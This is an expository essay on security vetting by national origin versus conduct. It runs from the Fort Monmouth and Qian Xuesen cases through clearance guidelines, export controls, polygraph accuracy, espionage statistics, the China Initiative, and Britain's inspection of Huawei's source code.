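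It is harder to tell how much of the imbalance came from prejudice. The laboratories employed many Jewish scientists because private ones, such as Bell Labs, had often refused to hire them or had limited their numbers. Chance alone is still a very unlikely explanation. If half the engineers were Jewish, as about half the households in the Rosenbergs' housing project were, the chance that random suspensions would include at least 39 Jews among the 42 would be about 3 in a billion. But investigators followed one suspicious friendship to the next, so a single circle of college friends could supply many cases. Oshinsky nevertheless calls the civilian security force very anti-Semitic, and a lawyer for many of the scientists said the same of its head. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, asked the army to investigate whether anti-Semitism had played a part. The FBI's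 notes on the housing project suggest that networks and prejudice were hard to separate, since informants had imagined some of the supposed friendships.

The suspensions also disrupted defence work. In 1953 the laboratories were linking radar to early computers to coordinate defences against Soviet bombers, and looking for ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. By the following spring 21 employees were still suspended without a final decision, and another 24 had lost their clearances but kept their jobs. In The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly*, John Phelps, who studied the cases for the Federation of American Scientists, said that these 24 formed a "so-called leper colony". He warned that cases like this could seriously hamper military research. The journalist Walter Millis wrote at the time that the investigation had demoralised the scientists. Neither man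 measured the lost work, but the screening clearly harmed the laboratories, which did without trained engineers for up to five years and then took them back.

### Qian Xuesen

The Fort Monmouth engineers were American employees who could eventually go back to their jobs. Qian Xuesen, whose name Americans then spelled Tsien, was a Chinese citizen, and his case ended when he left for China.

Qian came to the United States as a student in 1935 and joined a group of rocket researchers at the California Institute of Technology. He became one of the country's leading experts on jet propulsion, and after the war the Army Air Forces made him a colonel and had him help study Germany's V-2 missile. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship, as Macmillan's *The American Promise* notes. On 6 June 1950 FBI agents visited him and alleged that parties he had attended as a graduate student were really meetings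 of Unit 122 of the Pasadena Communist Party. The government revoked his clearance, and two weeks later he decided to return to China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*.

Qian's heritage seems to have helped draw attention to him. Day's *A dragon in winter* traces the affair to his request to visit his elderly parents in China, which made an official uneasy. Qian had made the same trip in 1947 with the government's approval, before the Communists took power. While officials considered the new request, the FBI found his name on a list of people at the suspected party meeting. But ancestry does not explain the whole investigation, because the FBI also pursued other members of the Caltech circle, most of whom were not Chinese. One of them, Sidney Weinbaum, had hosted one of the gatherings and went to prison for perjury after denying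 that he had been a Communist.

Whether Qian had joined the Communist Party is still disputed. The FBI claimed to have found him on a 1938 membership list under the alias John Decker, according to *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, and immigration officials ruled in 1951 that he had been a member. Qian denied it, and Caltech colleagues, including his mentor Theodore von Kármán, wrote to the government on his behalf. *Early Cold War*, a university exhibit, concludes that he took part in some Communist gatherings but that his political allegiance at the time is still unknown. According to Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen*, members of the group used some of these gatherings to discuss their campaign against the segregation of Pasadena's swimming pool.

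Party membership would not have made him a spy. The historian Zuoyue Wang says there is no evidence that Qian ever spied for China or worked as an intelligence agent in the United States. In 1938 the Communist Party of China did not rule the country, and the Pasadena party was a legal organisation. If the FBI was right about the list, the screen correctly detected a past association, but that association did not necessarily show allegiance to a foreign state.

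The government's next steps served no clear purpose. Officials stopped Qian from leaving and held him for about two weeks at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles. They then began proceedings to deport him but forbade him to leave because he knew too much about American rockets. For most of the next five years he could not travel outside the Los Angeles area. Many accounts call this house arrest, though he continued to teach at Caltech. In 1955 Eisenhower let him go, at about the time China released a group of captured American airmen.

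In China, Qian led the development of the Dongfeng missiles and was central to the country's space programme, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called his deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did" and said that Qian was no more a Communist than Kimball himself. Qian's later career is weak evidence of what he intended in 1950, because he had applied for US citizenship the year before the FBI's visit and decided to leave only after losing his clearance. He might have gone home eventually anyway, since his parents were there and the new government wanted scientists. But if officials hoped to keep his knowledge from China, taking away his American career was a poor way to do it.

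### Spies who passed

Screening by association also let real spies through. Judith Coplon, who worked in the Justice Department section that registered foreign agents, kept her job after Truman's loyalty programme began. In March 1949 the FBI arrested her on her way to meet a Soviet official, with copies of FBI reports in her handbag. Juries convicted her twice, but she never served her sentences because of legal faults in how the FBI had caught her. William Weisband, a Russian linguist at the army's codebreaking agency, stayed in his post until 1950. By then he had told Moscow that the Americans were reading its messages.

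Loyalty boards exposed neither Coplon nor Weisband. Venona, the army's project to decode Soviet intelligence cables, exposed Coplon, and another espionage investigation led the FBI to Weisband. Defectors from the Soviet networks also provided evidence. Elizabeth Bentley told the government about widespread Soviet espionage in 1945, two years before the loyalty order, according to CIA's *Venona* (1996). Sources like these pointed the FBI to specific acts and people.

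A screen for communist sympathies would not catch a spy who worked for a non-communist country. Joseph Petersen, a codebreaker at the National Security Agency, had passed secret documents to the Netherlands, an American ally, for years. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* reports that he offered to give something to the FBI agents questioning him, and that they were surprised when he produced a set of ciphers.

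The sociologist Edward Shils wrote in 1956 that the whole system assumed spies came from people who felt a kinship with Soviet ideology, could be blackmailed or influenced, or talked too freely. The first part of this fairly described the wartime networks. Rosenberg and Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave Moscow secrets from the atomic bomb project, both spied out of conviction. But such spies then became rarer. *A Culture of Secrecy* judges that the Communist Party in America was completely neutralised by about 1950, and that Soviet espionage had no major successes after the atomic laboratory at Los Alamos. Eisenhower's order widened the grounds for suspicion in 1953, when there were probably fewer ideological spies to find but at least as many loyal people with an old friend in the party.

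### The right to see the evidence

Two Supreme Court decisions limited the programmes. One, *Cole v. Young* (1956), concerned a food and drug inspector whom the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had dismissed for associating with alleged Communists. A 1950 law let certain agencies dismiss people summarily in the interest of national security, and Eisenhower had extended this power to every agency. The Court ruled that the law covered only jobs that directly affected national security, so a department had to show that a job was sensitive before using the law to dismiss the person who held it.

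*Greene v. McElroy* (1959) concerned William Greene, an engineer and executive who did sensitive work at a company that made equipment for the navy. He lost his clearance over alleged Communist associations, including those of his former wife. His employer then had no work for him and let him go. The hearing boards relied on statements from informants he never saw and could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to take away a person's livelihood through such a procedure. It did not decide whether the Constitution would permit the procedure if Congress or the president authorised it, so the government could still write new rules.

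Cross-examination would have mattered in many of the earlier cases. The Harvard Crimson reported that Abraham Chasanow, a navy employee, was suspended for 13 months without a chance to confront the witnesses against him. The Fort Monmouth employees never faced their accusers either. Milton Rosenberg's accuser did appear in person, and withdrew his story as soon as an examiner questioned him about it.

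In February 1960, Eisenhower issued new rules that generally let defence contractors' employees cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for confidential informants. The Workers Defense League, a labour rights group, objected that the agency's head could decide whether to allow the questioning. The League argued that this made one official both prosecutor and judge, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower's New Security Order for Defense Workers*. Neither the Court's decisions nor the new rules stopped officials from treating a person's associations as evidence of allegiance.

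## Conduct rules, polygraphs and the China Initiative: what replaced screening by heritage

American officials may no longer refuse a security clearance because of where an applicant's family came from. President Bill Clinton set that rule in *Executive Order 12968* (August 1995). The same order reserves clearances for US citizens, with narrow exceptions, and under later rules, officials must also consider an applicant's relatives abroad. Conduct counts for much more than it did in 1943, but origin still affects whom officials examine and how much an applicant has to explain.

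### What a clearance depends on

The law treats citizenship and national origin separately. An engineer who was born in Shanghai and became an American citizen is eligible for a security clearance on the same terms as one born in Ohio, but a colleague with only Chinese citizenship cannot get a full clearance. An agency that badly needs a foreigner's expertise can grant limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States would release to the person's own government, and only if the agency can investigate the past ten years of the person's life.

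Citizens seeking a clearance must show a history that "affirmatively indicates loyalty", and officials resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Anyone refused a clearance is entitled to written reasons, the supporting documents on request, a personal appearance and an appeal to a panel that includes two people from outside the security field. These protections are much stronger than those the Fort Monmouth engineers had, but an agency head can withhold any of them by certifying that it would reveal classified information, and the order makes that certification final. The Pentagon still decides contractors' cases under the rules Eisenhower issued in February 1960, as a 2026 ruling from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals shows.

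Officials judge each clearance case by 13 guidelines that took effect in June 2017. The Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance rules as Security Executive Agent, issued them as the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually called SEAD 4. They cover debt, drinking, drug use, crime, lying on forms and mishandling documents, among other things. On allegiance, SEAD 4 acknowledges that "there is no positive test", only negative indicators such as supporting acts against the United States. "Association or sympathy" can still count against an applicant, as it did under Truman, but where Truman's boards worked from a list of organisations, the association or sympathy now has to be with people or groups involved in things like espionage, sabotage or political violence.

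Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers foreign relatives. Contact with a relative abroad can disqualify an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Officials are supposed to consider which country the relative lives in and whether that country is known for seeking secrets from Americans. They then weigh reasons to discount the risk, such as contact that is rare and casual, or ties to the United States so deep that the applicant would put American interests first in any conflict.

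Two engineers have identical records, and each phones their mother every Sunday. If one mother lives in Toronto and the other in Beijing, the second engineer starts at a disadvantage she did nothing to cause and has to offset it with evidence about her life in America. The sensible reason for this is that the Chinese government can threaten the mother in Beijing whatever her daughter believes, so the daughter may be a security risk even if she is loyal. The Czech warning about DeepSeek relied on similar reasoning.

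Dual citizenship counts against applicants less than it used to. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for people with clearances, eight years of review produced only one major change to the guidelines, in the section on foreign preference. Under the new text, a second citizenship does not disqualify an American unless there is objective evidence that it conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to hide it. It counts in the applicant's favour if the citizenship comes only from a parent or a birthplace and nothing else suggests a foreign preference.

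The two guidelines can lead to different answers about the same person. In June 2026 the administrative judge in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (Harvey, 2026) found that an applicant had answered the concerns about foreign preference but not those about foreign influence, and denied the clearance. In the ruling under the 1960 rules, another applicant faced allegations under both guidelines and under a third, on outside activities, but got a clearance. RAND, a research organisation, describes the method as a common-sense judgement of the whole person in which no single issue disqualifies anyone automatically. This flexibility protects people from checklists like the Japanese American Joint Board's, under which schooling in Japan was enough to fail someone. It also makes outcomes hard to predict. Because officials are instructed to resolve doubts in favour of national security, they knowingly accept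 some false positives.

Agencies now check people continuously after granting them a clearance. Clinton's order let agencies investigate employees at any time while they had access, but for years agencies relied mainly on periodic reinvestigations. Under continuous vetting, automated searches of criminal, financial and other records produce an alert when something changes. Most alerts concern something a person has done or that has happened to them, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. Like having a relative abroad, being in debt is weak evidence of disloyalty, because nearly everyone in either situation is loyal, but a person can pay off a debt.

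Outsiders cannot easily judge how well continuous vetting works. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that contractors wanted more data on how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, manages and resolves alerts. The agency was gathering more information in response. Until the agency releases figures, contractors cannot work out what share of alerts identify a real security problem.

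### Substantive contacts and export controls

The clearest attempt to replace nationality with conduct is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of American weapons and related technical data. When a foreign company lawfully received such data, the United States used to require separate approval for many of its employees from other countries to see it, based on their nationality or place of birth. Foreign companies complained that this was burdensome and conflicted with human rights law in their own countries.

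Since August 2011, section 126.18 of the regulations has let such a company screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries instead. The current text, in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lists regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships, a home there and payments from there. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most tightly restricted countries, including China, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

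The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that introduced the rule, explained that family ties alone would not disqualify an employee if there was no risk of diversion, and that travel would not automatically do so. Contact with a restricted country's officials would bring closer scrutiny, even if they were relatives.

One commenter on the draft wanted to keep the birthplace test and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, engineers whom American courts had convicted of crimes involving military or aerospace technology and China. The State Department replied that the rule would not have applied to them because all three were naturalised Americans, and that all three would have failed a test of substantive contacts. Gowadia was born in India, so a search for people born in China would have missed him. But the department's reply relied on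 hindsight, because investigators knew about the men's contacts by then. An employer screening them earlier would have depended partly on what they chose to disclose.

The same section of the rules also still uses nationality. A separate exemption covers employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. If they meet its other conditions, such as signing a non-disclosure agreement where one is required, nobody has to check their contacts. A Belgian who visits Beijing every month could qualify, but a Belgian colleague who also holds Indian citizenship could not, even if they never travel. The contacts test is formally the fallback for companies that local law prevents from using the nationality exemption.

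Other export rules still depend heavily on nationality. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the Commerce Department treats it as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how the department extended its controls to AI models on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

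The article argues that laboratories should vet staff by what they can access, with the most rigorous checks for the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. It cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so a ban by nationality would exclude a large part of the workforce. But current law does not let companies decide every case by contacts and conduct, because the government's policy under ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, whatever a company's vetting finds.

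### The polygraph's two settings

A test aimed at the individual can fail as badly as screening by origin. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning, and an examiner infers from these whether the person is lying. Agencies have used it to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories and other sensitive sites. The National Research Council compared two settings of the test for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. Examiners could set it either to catch most of the spies or to fail few loyal employees.

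| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

On the sensitive setting, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 people. On the strict setting, the test would classify more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but miss 8 of the 10 spies. An agency that passed everyone without a test would be right about 99.9 percent of employees.

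These figures are too favourable to the polygraph. They assume an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the Council thought screening in the field was very unlikely to reach that level. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which the subjects knew exactly what they were lying about. Screening questions are vaguer. An employee who once mentioned something about work to a spouse may not know whether that counts as unauthorised disclosure. Spies also have good reason to learn how to control the reactions that the machine measures, and some methods of doing so appear to work in the laboratory.

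Heritage can influence a polygraph test even if no examiner asks about it. The Council found evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups or are already under suspicion may react in ways that look like deception. An engineer who knows that colleagues distrust her because of her birthplace may be more anxious about the same question than a colleague who is trusted. The available research could not show how often this happens.

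The Council saw some value in polygraphs. People who believe in the machine may confess or decide not to apply for a job, and the test is more useful on suspects in a particular crime than for screening. But the Council advised agencies to use a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further. Unlike doctors, who can follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, polygraph examiners have no better test to turn to. A pass can also do harm if it leads an agency to relax its other precautions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, in 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause. SEAD 4 forbids agencies to take action against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

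### Who has spied

The history of American espionage supports foreign origin as a marker of risk more than the wartime and Fort Monmouth cases suggest. Katherine Herbig, a researcher working for the Defense Department, studied Americans involved in espionage since 1947. She used a database that PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research centre, built from press reports and scholarship. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* reports that divided loyalty was the only or main motive in fewer than one in five cases between 1947 and 1990, but in about half of those since 1990. The more recent offenders were also more likely to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) later extended the study to 2015.

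Money mattered less than it had. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 80 percent of the spies since 1990 received no payment, so vetting that looks mainly for financial trouble would miss many of them. Naturalised citizens, who make up less than a tenth of the population, were heavily over-represented among these spies. But 65 percent were born in the United States, and a screen based on foreign birth would have missed them.

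In an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Alex Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, against either the government or private organisations. This group is wider than the one in Herbig's data and includes foreigners who would not appear there. Of the 1,485, 890 were born abroad, 583 in the United States, and the birthplace of 12 was unknown. The Cato Institute turned these counts into yearly rates, and its separate analysis of Chinese immigrants does the same for people born in China. The last column below divides each rate by 30 to show roughly how many people would have to live in the country for 30 years to yield one identified spy.

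| Born in | Yearly chance of being identified as a spy | People per spy over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 13.1 million | 437,000 |
| Any other country | 1 in 2.2 million | 73,000 |
| China | 1 in 404,000 | 13,500 |

People born in China were thus about 32 times as likely to be identified as spies as people born in the United States. That makes birthplace a much stronger marker than the one in the opening example, which was ten times as common among the disloyal. Screening a population by birthplace would still be hopeless, because it would flag about 13,500 people for each spy it found. Even if spies were a hundred times as common among the staff of a weapons laboratory as in the general population, about 134 of every 135 employees born in China would complete a thirty-year career without spying.

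A search limited to people born in China would also miss many spies. According to the Cato Institute, 171 of the 276 people who spied for China were born there. Most of the other 105 were born in the United States (24 percent of the total) or Taiwan (7 percent).

Both datasets include only people whom investigators found. If the FBI watched Chinese-born scientists more closely than others, it would have caught a larger share of the spies among them, and the true ratio would be lower than 32, though nobody knows by how much. Only a very large bias would explain the whole difference, however, and Chinese intelligence services have a reason to approach people who speak Chinese and have family in China. The absolute rates could also be too low because they omit undetected spies, but even if there were ten times as many spies, more than 99.9 percent of Chinese-born residents would be innocent.

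### The China Initiative

The last two years of Nowrasteh's data overlap with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter Chinese espionage and theft of trade secrets. The programme used a link to China to decide which cases deserved attention. Officials had reason to focus on China. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. In one case, a jury in 2021 convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets.

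The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* assembled its own database and found 77 cases against 148 people, 130 of whom (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. Of the 148, 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Most of the other 108 still had cases pending, and many of them were outside the United States. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets.

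A high share of Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias. At least 69 percent of the people in Nowrasteh's data who spied for China were born there or in Taiwan, and some of the American-born may have had Chinese ancestry. Even an unbiased search for China's agents would probably find a disproportionate number of people with Chinese roots. The programme also prosecuted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, who was convicted in 2021 of lying about payments and a post he had accepted from China.

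The more serious problem was in universities, where prosecutors increasingly charged researchers with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations or funding to their employers or to the agencies that paid for their work. Disclosure rules govern conduct and apply to everyone. But suppose 5 percent of all researchers have left something off a form, and investigators check only researchers with links to China, 1,000 in all. They will find about 50 offenders, all with links to China, even though researchers with those links are no more careless or dishonest than their colleagues.

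In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accusing him of hiding links to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant. They dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them he had not been required to report those links. The prosecutors had treated an omission as a sign of deception before establishing whether he had to disclose the links.

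Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the programme. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which Congress restricts from funding joint work with China. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had wrongly told Hu's university Hu was connected to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021, and in September the judge acquitted him for lack of evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The university had dismissed Hu after his arrest but later reinstated him, much as the army reinstated most of the engineers it had suspended at Fort Monmouth.

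Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after an internal review. He said the prosecutors had acted on genuine national security concerns, but he thought that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He was also concerned about the effect on scientists, and promised that his division would supervise research cases more closely and consider whether criminal charges were the right response. He still considered China an unusual threat, but moved the work into a broader strategy that also covered countries such as Russia and Iran.

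### Attempts to bring it back

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report would have directed the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that this was necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. The proposed instruction, quoted in a letter from two opponents in Congress, Chu and Hirono, called for an office dedicated to Chinese espionage and influence against American businesses, research institutions and universities. They noted that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the two previous years.

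It did so again in January 2026. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* reports that the final budget does not direct the department to establish a China Initiative. The Forum had campaigned against the proposal and organised a letter of opposition supported by more than 1,000 academics.

The Justice Department can open investigations without an instruction from Congress. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told a panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports his account of a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of Fisher's clients had had their homes searched, and border officers had stopped others. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) describes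 a wider belief among immigration lawyers and civil rights advocates that the administration has rebuilt the programme without using its name.

Defence lawyers see the people under suspicion, so they are well placed to notice an increase but not to measure it across the country. Fisher said that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. Investigators may be finding little, they may be more careful than they were with Chen and Hu, or the cases may be new.

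## Britain's inspection of Huawei code, 2010 to 2020

Vetting officers can question a person and search records, but they cannot read the person's intentions. Software is easier to examine because officials can ask the supplier for the code. Britain did this with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The government had always considered Huawei a higher-risk supplier, but it let network operators buy from the company and arranged for engineers to inspect the products. In 2020, after almost ten years of this arrangement, ministers decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks.

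### A centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and ran on an annual budget agreed with the company, so Huawei paid for the inspection of its own products. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported on it every year to the government's National Security Adviser.

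The government had more say than Huawei over who did the work. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led in appointing the centre's senior managers. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the list of products to inspect. All staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). Britain therefore relied partly on the trustworthiness of about 40 people when it judged whether the equipment was safe.

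The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and network operators such as BT and Vodafone. The members approved the annual reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020 unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted some very critical findings about the company.

The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), their audit for 2019 found the controls effective, though Huawei had received three inspection reports about low-impact faults before the NCSC or the operators formally received them. Normally Huawei, the NCSC and the operators got the results at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while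 British operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

The centre evaluated 27 products in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

### Matching the code to the network

Programmers write source code, which other engineers can read. A build process turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector can learn about a network from source code only if that code produced the binary in the network. A dishonest supplier could hand over clean source code and install a binary built from different code.

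Inspectors can test for this by building the product themselves from the source code and comparing the result with the supplier's release. They call a match binary equivalence. HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it in 2017, three months ahead of the agreed deadline. HCSEC noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one.

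The inspectors had therefore worked from incomplete code for more than six years. During that time, the Board still judged in the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. Its assessments became more negative after the inspectors could see more of the code.

The inspectors had all the source code, but Huawei's disorderly build process made it hard to confirm that the code matched Huawei's software. The computers that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different results from the same code. If the inspectors' binary differed from Huawei's, the cause could be either tampering or the build process itself.

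By July 2018, after much work, the centre and Huawei could reliably rebuild one product, a piece of broadband equipment. Eight months later no British operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks could not accommodate. In the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the Board wondered whether there was any point in continuing and thought Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch. The centre had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, but Huawei still treated each one as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep up the effort.

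Huawei also supplied many versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, the equipment at a phone mast, for four operators. Huawei said that all five came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries.

### Faults and their causes

In July 2018, and again in 2019 and 2020, the Board told the National Security Adviser that it could give only limited assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. The problem was the quality of Huawei's engineering, which the NCSC thought fell short of good industry practice.

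In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. One 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code, in four different versions. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

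Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory, which check that the data will fit. In several places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone who searched the code for unsafe functions by name could miss these calls. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

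In the most serious case, in 2019, inspectors found critical flaws in code that handled user traffic on fixed broadband equipment. British operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei supplied a patch on time, but the patch added a hidden command that switched off a whole layer of security checks. Such a command could serve as a backdoor, but the NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor procedures for fixing faults and a complete lack of security awareness.

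In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects in Huawei's code were "a result of Chinese state interference". It thought they came from a lack of basic engineering competence, and that many different attackers could exploit them. As far as it knew, nobody had used the vulnerabilities found in 2019 against a British network.

The faults that the inspectors found are much easier to explain by bad engineering than by a plot, because so many were ordinary mistakes, including ones that made Huawei's own products harder to maintain. But a spy who wanted to avoid blame would try to plant a flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake, and in Huawei's code it would have been one among hundreds. The NCSC's judgement also did not cover what Huawei might do if the Chinese government later gave it an order.

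The reports do not show how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. HCSEC inspected only Huawei's products, so nobody knows how many faults the same engineers would have found in equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, the other main suppliers of Britain's mobile networks. Similarly, prosecutors under the China Initiative looked for disclosure errors mainly among researchers with links to China, so they learned little about how common such errors were among other researchers.

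### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could stay in Britain's 5G networks, with limits. It barred high-risk suppliers from the core, the most sensitive part of the network, and capped their share of the access network, which connects phones to masts, at 35 percent. The NCSC (2020) also advised operators to use a high-risk supplier only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage the risks from that supplier. Huawei was the only supplier with such a plan, and HCSEC was central to it.

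Six months later the government reversed its decision because of American sanctions. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. Huawei coped by stockpiling parts and replacing American components with its own designs, and the NCSC thought it could manage the resulting changes. In May 2020 the United States extended its restrictions to chips that Huawei had designed. Manufacturers anywhere now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with these chips if they made them with controlled American technology, which nearly all chipmakers use.

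The NCSC thought Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, a major engineering task for a company whose engineering the NCSC already distrusted. Alternatively, Huawei could make chips without American tools, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. Either way, Britain would be buying hurriedly redesigned equipment, and in the second case HCSEC would also have to examine the new manufacturing tools. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in this equipment would be extremely difficult and might be impossible.

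The American sanctions also stopped Britain from inspecting Huawei's new products. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the blacklist too, so Huawei could not legally send it the affected equipment, designs or binaries. To get round this, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

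On 14 July 2020 ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and said all Huawei equipment must be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), which announced the decision, gave the American sanctions as the reason. Neither the announcement nor the NCSC's published analysis cited a backdoor or any other evidence that Huawei had acted for the Chinese state. When the government issued legal orders to 35 operators two years later, it gave the same reason in *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

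Politics probably mattered too. Fortune (2020) reported that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and from many of its own members of parliament. Huawei said the decision was "about US trade policy and not security" (TechHQ, *Huawei to be stripped from UK 5G networks by 2027*). *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, also described the sanctions as the main cause and found no fundamental rethink of technical security. But Huawei's reply leaves out that the sanctions had created a real security problem by making future equipment much harder to inspect.

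That problem does not fully explain why ministers ordered operators to remove equipment they already had. The NCSC advised against using the redesigned 5G products, but its plan still covered the existing ones. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the New Statesman that HCSEC had already vetted the installed equipment. The NCSC had considered removing Huawei from all of Britain's fixed and mobile networks and judged this far riskier than leaving the equipment in place.

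The government treated fibre broadband differently, letting operators keep buying from Huawei for a transitional period because Nokia was the only other established supplier. It did so although the NCSC warned that this would leave the country exposed to risk. Huawei's origin was the same in both markets, but Britain had more alternative suppliers for 5G. Even so, the government expected the 5G ban to delay the networks by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

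### Did inspection work?

The NCSC described the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the inspection system was working properly. An attacker can exploit a programming error whether a careless engineer or a spy put it there, so the inspectors could make networks safer without settling what Huawei intended. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the inspectors reported in 2020, although the Board saw no overall improvement in the company's engineering that year. Because British officials understood the equipment fairly well, they could also tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency.

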